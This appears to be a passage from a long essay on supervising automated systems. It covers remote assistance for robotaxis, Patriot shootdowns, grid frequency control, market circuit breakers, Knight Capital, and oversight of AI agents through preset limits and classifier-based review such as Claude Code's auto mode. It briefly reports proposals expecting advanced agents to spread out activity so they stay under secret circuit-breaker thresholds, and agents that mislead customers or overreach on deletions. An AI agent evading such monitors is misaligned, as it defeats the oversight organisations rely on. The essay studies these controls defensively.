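The helper is in the loop only when the car waits for her answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that helpers do not continuously watch any car, so the car's software decides when to involve a person. Because the car handles anything that needs a fast reaction, the signal delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds matters much less than if the helper were steering. This also lets about 70 helpers serve 3,000 cars, if few cars request help at once.

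Other companies give people more power. May Mobility says in its letter that its helpers can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, and this approval step is a gate. Tesla says in its letter that its operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how rare interventions are. Markey's office also points out that the safe fallback state relies on the car being able to reach the roadside without help. A car that cannot navigate a confusing junction may also be unable to find a safe route off it.

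### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US transport safety board, which had not yet determined a probable cause.

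Waymo had problems with school buses before the helper's mistake in January. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. But the January case is the clearest test of remote advice, because the car had stopped correctly before it requested advice.

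Lack of time does not explain the error, because the car was stationary and could have waited until the bus moved off. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the helper outdated information, but the bus already had its arms out when the car stopped and kept them out.

The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do that when the advice conflicts with something its sensors detect reliably, such as a cyclist in its path. In this case, the car would have needed the information it was requesting to reject the answer. Cars are therefore least able to reject bad advice on the questions where they most need help.

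If the helper had wrongly answered "yes", the car would only have waited a little longer than necessary, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. Waymo could require a second helper to agree before a car drops a precaution it has already taken, much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match. This would cause some delay, but only when the car can safely wait.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

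By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. McCain and colleagues found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

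McCain and colleagues conclude that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. They advise governments not to require approval of every action, because they think this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from looser rules, though that does not make the figures wrong.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one without interrupting, while those who let the system run have longer turns in which to interrupt. Anthropic's later study found about five actions per instruction in sessions where the user seemed a novice at the task, and twelve where the user seemed an expert. Combining the two studies gives one interruption per 100 actions for new users and one per 133 for experienced ones. This comparison is rough because the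 studies define experience differently, but it suggests that experienced users may not be stopping a larger share of actions. McCain and colleagues also found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

Independent data suggest that developers mostly correct coding agents after the work is done. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns but objected to the agent's output in 45.7 per cent, about ten times as many. Only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived into what users saved to their projects. Correcting work afterwards is sensible for draft code, which a developer can discard before anybody runs it, but it doesn't help when a command deletes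 a database in nine seconds.

The two studies show that people who know a coding agent well prefer to supervise it this way, in work where most mistakes are easy to undo. Neither study measured how many dangerous actions the users caught.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air defence system shows how this kind of supervision can fail when mistakes are fatal. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with the US Army's air defences. A Patriot battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

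The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the crew fired on the computer's recommendation, so this was closer to a mistaken approval than a missed veto. The crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

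Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When interference between radars created a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the order let the first available launcher fire at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

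Hawley's objection extends beyond these two crews. He argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine and stepping in at the right moment. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Supervision also takes away the practice that would prepare an operator for that minute. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. If Hawley is right, operators may become worse at supervising a machine as it becomes more reliable.

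Rare targets made the task harder. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the war. US Patriot units mistakenly engaged coalition aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 flights. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) notes that these were two of the units' eleven engagements. The mistakes were therefore 18 per cent of engagements, even though the system classified almost every aircraft correctly, because there were so few enemy missiles to engage.

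### When a veto works

Supporters can reply that requiring human approval for each launch would have been worse against real missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force insisted on authorising each launch itself. Hawley says missiles often arrive too fast for this, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He still supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, with better-trained crews who know the system makes mistakes.

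According to this reply, a veto is worth having only if a person has enough time to understand the problem and stop the action, and if the display offers evidence that does not depend on the machine's own classification. The F/A-18 case failed the first condition, since only the interceptor's flight time remained once the launcher had fired. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had a minute but little to check the computer against. Patriot screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew would have learned little by studying the icon more closely, because the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly throughout the war, and the Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars.

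Independent evidence has to come from a source that would not fail for the same reason, such as a second radar or a flight plan. The engineer might count the orders directly from the orders table instead of relying on the agent's summary. Even then, she can get it wrong. The helper in Michigan had time, and a person's judgment is at least separate from the car's, but the helper still wrongly answered "No".

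If people have too little time to intervene or no independent evidence, the system should wait whenever waiting is safe. Waiting isn't safe when a missile is incoming, so people have to set limits on the system before the missile appears. For example, the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If a battery is not allowed to fire into a corridor, a pilot flying along it has some protection even when the operators have no time to think.

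## The case for limits set in advance and enforced by machines

Supporters of keeping a human over the loop want to control most fast decisions with limits that people set in advance and machines enforce. People take as long as they need to decide what a system may do, and automatic rules then apply their decision at machine speed. For example, people can decide before an emergency that a missile battery may not fire into a certain corridor, and a machine enforces that limit during the emergency. Similarly, the engineer's daily cap on deletions applies to all 400 of an agent's commands, even though she has no time to read them.

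The program that enforces the limit needs much less information than a reviewer. To approve a deletion, the engineer has to understand which orders the company still needs, whereas the program only has to count rows, which it can do almost instantly and without tiring. But it will enforce a bad limit as reliably as a good one, so the case for such limits depends on whether people can choose good ones beforehand and whether the harms they worry about show up in something a program can measure.

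### How power grids divide control by speed

All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 60 hertz in North America. When customers use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. It falls quickly after a large plant fails, so the other plants have to respond before anyone in a control room could find out what has happened. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a guide from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a continuum of controls that act over different periods:

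- **Seconds:** A governor on each generator measures the frequency and adjusts the generator's output. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) classes this as primary control, an immediate response based on local equipment. It doesn't depend on a message from anywhere else.
- **Minutes:** A regional control centre's computer changes the output of several plants, and dispatchers make further adjustments by hand. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) gives NERC's definition of this layer.
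- **Longer periods:** Dispatchers start, stop or reschedule plants so that enough reserve is available for the next failure.

A governor follows a rule that engineers set in advance. If P is the generator's capacity, f the normal frequency and Δf the change in frequency, the change in output is roughly

ΔP = −(P / R) × (Δf / f)

A generator's governor adjusts output according to a setting called droop, often 5 per cent. If the frequency on a 60-hertz grid drops by 0.06 hertz, or 0.1 per cent, a 600-megawatt generator with this setting raises its output by 12 megawatts. The governor responds the same way whether the frequency dropped because a plant failed or because a million people switched on their kettles.

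The slower layer also has to avoid undoing the work of the faster one. Each region's control computer calculates an area control error (ACE), which in simplified form is

ACE = E + βΔf

Here E is how much more power the region exports than it had scheduled, and β is the number of megawatts it should contribute for each hertz of deviation. Suppose seven equal regions share a grid, each with a β of 1,000, and one of them loses a 350-megawatt plant. The frequency falls by 0.05 hertz, and the governors in each region add 50 megawatts. The six undamaged regions each export 50 megawatts more than planned, so their ACE is 50 − 50 = 0 and their computers change nothing. The region with the failed plant imports 300 megawatts more than planned, so its ACE is −300 − 50 = −350, which matches the output it lost. Its computer has the region's other plants make up that amount. As the frequency recovers,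 governors everywhere return to their normal positions and can respond to another failure.

People choose the droop, the value of β and the size of the reserves, but nobody approves the governors' individual responses. Dispatchers handle whatever lasts long enough for them to understand it.

A company could control its AI agents in a similar way. Payment software would refuse any payment over a limit, another program would compare total spending with the budget every few minutes, and a manager would revise the budget each week. The comparison with a grid is imperfect, though. Every generator can measure the grid's frequency, which indicates whether the whole grid is in balance. An agent cannot measure what the company's other agents are spending unless somebody builds a shared counter, and many harms have no obvious measure.

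### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can know what a governor will do because it is simple. Run-time assurance lets them use a controller that is too complex for that, such as a large neural network. The complex controller runs the system in ordinary conditions while a monitor checks how close the system is to a limit. If the system gets too close, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller that engineers have already verified. The computer scientist Lui Sha helped to develop an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has much the same structure, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller.

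The attraction is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. They have to prove that the monitor will switch early enough and that the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Take a warehouse robot moving towards a shelf at speed v. If the switch takes time t and the brakes slow the robot at rate b, the backup needs a distance of

vt + v² / (2b)

At 2 metres a second, with a tenth of a second to switch and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. At 4 metres a second it needs 4.4 metres, so a fixed margin that is safe at the lower speed is far too small at the higher one. The proof also depends on the braking rate. If a wet floor halves that rate, the slower robot needs 2.2 metres. With only 1.2 metres of margin, it will hit the shelf even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. Engineers can assume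 the floor is always wet, but the backup will then interrupt a lot of harmless work.

A software agent can have a crude version of this protection. When the agent proposes a payment, a short program compares it with the account's limits and holds it if it would exceed them. Engineers can test this program thoroughly without understanding the agent's language model. This is harder for an agent that writes to customers. Software can hold an email as easily as a payment, but no simple program can tell which emails are misleading.

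### The five-second pause

Financial exchanges use preset limits to control thousands of traders at once. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarizes a joint report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The regulators concluded that an investor triggered the crash by deciding to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

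The investor's program sold contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This was a preset limit, but it was tied to an unsuitable quantity. High volume usually means that a market can absorb more sales, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the program sold faster as a result. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes when an automatic pause interrupted trading, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

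*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes the last moments before the pause. Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures market, was speaking to a US Senate subcommittee. Many traders had left stop orders, instructions to sell if the price fell to a certain level. One stop order to sell 150 contracts at 1,062 points pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That set off more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059, and another order for 150 contracts then drove it to 1,056. Without the pause, the next batch of stop orders would have followed immediately.

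CME already had a circuit breaker for this situation. If stop orders were about to move the price by more than six points, or about half a per cent, the exchange would stop matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel most orders during the pause. The breaker tripped at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen by more than 40 points.

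Duffy had an interest in praising his own exchange's rule, but FOW reports that the regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased after the pause. The pause did not remove the cause of the fall, since the investor's program went on selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. Five seconds is too little time for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving trading programs a chance to place new orders. This is only one case, and nobody can know how far the futures would have fallen without the pause.

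Individual shares had no coordinated pause, so they provide a rough comparison with index futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but Duffy believed that orders then went to other venues with no such rule and fewer buyers. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares sold for one cent each. Some of the difference would have appeared anyway, because fewer people trade any one share than trade index futures. Still, a limit, like an approval gate, has to cover every route an order can take.

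The circuit breaker for the whole stock market never tripped. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 per cent, and at that time of day only a 20 per cent fall would have halted trading.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

Two years later, the brokerage Knight Capital showed what can happen when a firm has a limit but no machine enforces it. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million after a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

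Knight was installing new software on eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. The eighth server still had an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold, and stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore kept trading after filling them, and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

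People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Nothing stopped the server from sending orders once the account had passed its limit. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

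By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, a total of $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading in about a second, and if losses had been in the same proportion, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000. In practice, some orders would already have been on their way, and the account also held positions from other sources, so a strict block might sometimes have stopped legitimate trades. Even so, the automatic limit would have protected Knight far better than the attention of senior staff.

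The law already required such a block. Under an SEC rule adopted in 2010, brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls that stop orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, are clearly mistaken in price or size, or look like duplicates. People still have a role, since a broker must review its controls regularly and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

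Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but its wording did not meet the rule's requirements. In its reviews, the firm had mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Setting limits in advance gives people time to think, but Knight had more than a year to think about this rule and still left the most important limit unconnected.

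### Proposals for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar controls for AI agents that deal with one another. It considers the possibility that many specialised agents could together do everything a person can do before any single system could. The agents would trade in a controlled marketplace with monitored connections to the outside world. People would verify consequential outputs, but the paper warns that the number of interactions could make this impossible in practice.

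They therefore propose circuit breakers with several tiers. If some agents suddenly made far more transactions than usual, the marketplace could first raise their fees or limit how often they could act. A more serious problem would pause all non-essential activity. Other triggers might be a group of agents using an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. Each halt would trigger an analysis, and normal activity would resume only after the analysis had identified what was wrong. Stop commands would also have to reach any work that an agent had delegated.

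Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, for instance by spreading out a burst of transactions. They propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them over time. Duffy instead called for clear, public rules for financial markets that were consistent across exchanges. Publishing a threshold lets traders plan for a halt, but it also lets agents avoid triggering one. A marketplace might compromise by publishing its outer limits and keeping its early-warning triggers secret.

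In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose giving preset limits legal force. An independent register would link each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. That party would approve contracts and policies stating what the agent may do, with clauses that software can apply. Before each significant act, a program called a legal interlock would check the clauses and allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible party. Blycha and colleagues compare this party to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares, and who is responsible for the resulting trades without having seen them happen.

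The design also limits how many escalations reach the responsible person. If they arrive faster than an agreed rate, the interlock narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. When an organisation withdraws an agent's authority, the credentials of that agent and every agent working under it become invalid, and other companies' interlocks block dealings with them. Each credential also has an expiry date, in case a trading partner doesn't learn of the withdrawal. If the credential lasts an hour, the agent can mislead that partner for at most an hour.

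Both proposals are still largely untested. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of their measures as open research problems, and Blycha and colleagues have not yet run the simulations that would measure how many unlawful acts their design prevents. That design also works only among organisations that use it, and others could still choose to deal with an unregistered agent.

### How much can go wrong between checks

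Preset limits allow an organisation to calculate its greatest possible loss before a person next checks on its agents. With N agents, each taking a actions an hour and able to lose at most m dollars per action, the maximum loss over T hours is

L = N × a × m × T

Suppose a company has 200 agents that issue refunds. Each can issue 12 refunds an hour, no refund may exceed $500, and a manager checks the totals every hour. The maximum loss between checks is 200 × 12 × $500, or $1.2 million. A manager who approved the cap because a $500 mistake seemed tolerable may not have realised she was also accepting this much larger possible loss.

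Such a loss would require every agent to make the largest possible mistake every time, which is very unlikely if their mistakes are independent. But agents that use the same model and instructions can all make the same mistake at once. An update that caused them to misread a refund policy would affect all 200, much as Knight's attempted repair spread a fault from one server to eight.

The company therefore needs a limit on the group as well. If the average refund is $20, normal spending is about $48,000 an hour, so a group limit of $100,000 an hour leaves plenty of room. At the maximum rate of $20,000 a minute, the agents would reach it in five minutes. The manager could also limit the loss to $100,000 by checking every five minutes, but that would take 288 checks a day, and she would probably stop paying attention.

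The group limit needs careful programming. If all 200 agents read the running total just before it reaches $100,000, each may issue one more $500 refund, and together they would exceed the limit by up to $100,000. To prevent this, the shared counter can reserve the money for each refund before the agent issues it. The individual caps remain useful because without them one faulty agent could use up the group's allowance and leave the other 199 agents' customers waiting.

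The calculation assumes that the manager notices the problem at her first check. If she has a 50% chance of noticing it each time, she will need two checks on average, and the expected maximum loss without a group limit rises to $2.4 million. The calculation also assumes that m covers all the harm an action can do, but the $500 cap doesn't limit the harm done when an agent emails one customer's address to another.

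Setting a limit for the group is much harder when no one controls the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, distinguishes between agents within one organisation, agents in an environment with shared rules, and agents on the open internet. One organisation can set a limit for all its own agents. Organisations that share a platform would have to agree on a common limit, and on the open internet there may be nobody to set or enforce one. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

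### Limits that miss the danger or make it worse

The main objection to preset limits is that they cover only what somebody thought to measure. Blycha and colleagues accept that their clauses don't constrain anything they leave out. In one of their examples, an online business caps the value of each transaction and restricts trade to a list of approved partners. An agent could obey both limits while misleading customers about prices. Blycha and colleagues propose having an AI model assess acts against broader standards written in ordinary language and escalate doubtful ones. This might catch the misleading prices, but the system would then depend on a model's judgment and lose some of the certainty that makes simple limits attractive.

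A badly chosen limit can also cause harm. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the main index would stop trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would close the markets for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it did so again, and the markets closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

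The two thresholds were too close together. An investor who saw the index down 4 per cent had a reason to sell before a halt stopped her. After the first halt, she had even more reason to hurry, because a further fall of two percentage points would shut her out until the next day. Share prices might have fallen steeply anyway, since investors were already worried about the Chinese economy. But the speed with which prices reached the second threshold suggests that the rule, which was meant to calm investors, added to their panic.

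Power grids have had similar trouble with automatic protection. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's conclusion that many factors combined to cause it, including oscillations, poor voltage control, and power plants that disconnected as the voltage rose. Plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment, but these disconnections helped push the voltage higher, which made other plants disconnect.

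Power Magazine reports that some plants had set their limits lower than the rules required, so they disconnected too early, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The official limits also left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Each plant's limit protected its own equipment, but together the limits helped to cause a blackout in two countries. This was also the first European blackout caused by excess voltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), so earlier blackouts were a poor guide to it.

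### Learning from each halt

Supporters reply that a limit does not have to be right the first time, because people can revise it after each failure. US stock exchanges have done this for decades. After the crash of 1987, they introduced circuit breakers that halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. By the time the breakers first tripped, in October 1997, the index had grown so much that a fall of only about 7 per cent closed the market. The exchanges then changed the thresholds to percentages.

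After the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any single stock whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that this halt applied across all US markets, so traders could no longer send orders to another exchange. In 2013 the thresholds for halting the whole market became 7, 13 and 20 per cent. A 7 per cent fall halted trading on four days in March 2020, but the fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of them. This may be partly because the first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China.

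Limits that have worked may also need revision. An official advisory committee concluded that CME's five-second pause had worked in 2010 but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME still uses automatic pauses of a few seconds, and CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes one in which customers can submit, change or cancel orders before matching resumes.

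But people can learn the wrong lesson from a failure. In October 2011, Knight lost almost $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not asked whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

To learn from failures, an organisation must also be able to survive them. An exchange can resume trading after a halt, and regulators can cancel some of the worst trades. Where a single failure would do permanent harm, it makes sense to start with a very strict limit and relax it as evidence accumulates. Supporters of approval gates would want a person to approve those few actions as well, which is compatible with preset limits.

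## The case for automated review, with people handling exceptions and samples

Preset limits work on things a program can count, such as dollars spent or rows deleted, but counting doesn't catch every mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code). The user may have meant only the copies on one computer, but the agent tried to delete the ones on a shared server. Someone reading the exchange might have noticed the ambiguity.

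People can't review every action once there are many agents. If 300 agents each take one action a minute, and a person needs thirty seconds to judge each action, a company would need 150 people reviewing constantly. Automated review gives this work to a second AI model, which checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. People are in the loop for the escalated actions, which they handle themselves. They are over the loop for the rest, checking a sample and correcting the automated reviewer when it goes wrong.

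*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about software written by OpenAI's coding agents. The agents soon produce more code than people can check thoroughly, and nobody can assume the code is correct. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, with automated supervisors as possible helpers.

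People also seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about larger decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. The difference may be partly because most commands are harmless, while a plan leaves more room for disagreement. Still, it suggests that people are willing to overrule the agent when the decision seems worth their time.

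### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask for approval before most actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers, and it has since extended this "auto mode" to every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. **Fixed rules.** The software compares the action with rules that the user or her organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt for the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets it through. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule so broad that it would permit arbitrary code.
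2. **Low-risk actions.** The software allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. **The classifier.** Almost everything else goes to a second model, called the classifier, which decides whether to allow the action.
4. **Blocked actions.** If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.
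5. **Return to manual approval.** After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action.

As Anthropic first built it, the classifier worked in two stages to save time. The first stage made a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasoned at length about only the flagged actions and cleared many of them.

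In auto mode, some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. The main example is sending an organisation's private code or passwords to an outsider. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic lets organisations add their own absolute prohibitions. Other blocks cover destructive actions that a user might want, and she can lift these by naming the exact action. For example, the agent may force-push a branch, which can overwrite a project's shared history, if she tells it to force-push that branch, but not if she only asks it to "clean up the repo". If she tells the agent to wait for her review before it releases anything, the restriction holds until she lifts it, even if the agent concludes that she has finished reviewing.

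The software also denies an action when the classifier gives no usable answer. The return to manual approval is a less dependable safeguard because it requires someone to be present. If an agent runs unattended with no way to ask for approval, the software keeps refusing the blocked actions and the agent continues its other work.

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Requests to control other applications on the computer still go to the user.

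Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When to ask a person

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software should weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether to act or consult its user. For a proposed action, the reviewer should escalate when the expected harm avoided is greater than the cost of asking:

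p × c × H > k + D

As before, p is the chance that the action is harmful, c is the person's catch rate and H is the cost of the harm. Here k covers only the person's time, and D is the cost of the delay. This calculation uses a separate estimate of p for each action, whereas an approval gate applies one rule to a whole category of actions.

Suppose a purchasing agent is about to pay a $30,000 invoice from a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The automated reviewer estimates a 2 per cent chance that the payment is wrong, and an accountant would catch 70 per cent of wrong payments. Asking her to check it avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × $30,000, or $420. Her ten minutes cost $15 and the delay costs $50, so the reviewer should ask her. If the invoice were for $300, her check would save only $4.20 for the same $65. At these costs, the reviewer should escalate the larger payment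 whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.3 per cent, but the smaller one only when it is above about 31 per cent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a simple version of the rule for a person who is always right. An agent should then escalate whenever its chance of being correct is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, an agent should ask when its confidence is below 75 per cent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which considers a junior AI agent consulting a senior one, also accounts for the reliability of whoever answers. If the senior agent is right 95 per cent of the time and asking costs 1 per cent as much as a mistake, a junior agent that has finished its work should ask when its confidence is below 94 per cent. Under this rule, an agent wastes money if it asks somebody no more reliable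 than itself.

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires a good estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate their predictions were likely to be on tasks such as approving loans, then let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to escalate until its own reached 91 per cent. With time to reason and a reminder that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent.

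The researchers then trained a small model to write out the cost calculation, and it chose correctly almost every time, even on an unfamiliar type of task. When they stopped telling it how accurate its predictions were, it produced made-up figures and its score fell to about 84 per cent. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and larger ones may estimate their own accuracy better. But an organisation should measure how often its own reviewer's estimates are right before relying on them.

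Each request sent to a human reviewer also leaves less attention for later ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When she was sent all of 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when she was sent only 64 per cent of the actions. These results depend on an assumed rate of fatigue and a weak automated filter, so they are no guide to how real reviewers would perform. But if people tire in roughly this way, unnecessary requests make them more likely to miss dangerous actions later.

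When several agents send questions to the same person, each question delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that need a missing piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. An agent can search old records for it, ask the manager, or get on with other work. The model has separate penalties for interrupting her, for the time she spends answering, and for each period a task remains unfinished. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits.

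Wang and colleagues also prove that scoring each agent's question separately cannot always give the best order, because which question to answer first depends on the whole queue. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules. Their model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct.

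People tend to choose exceptions by category instead of estimating probabilities. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding. He switches it off when the agent comments on colleagues' work, and reads each comment before it goes out. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. These categories are crude, but anyone can tell whether an action is an email without trusting a machine's probability estimate.

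### Training a machine to take over from a person

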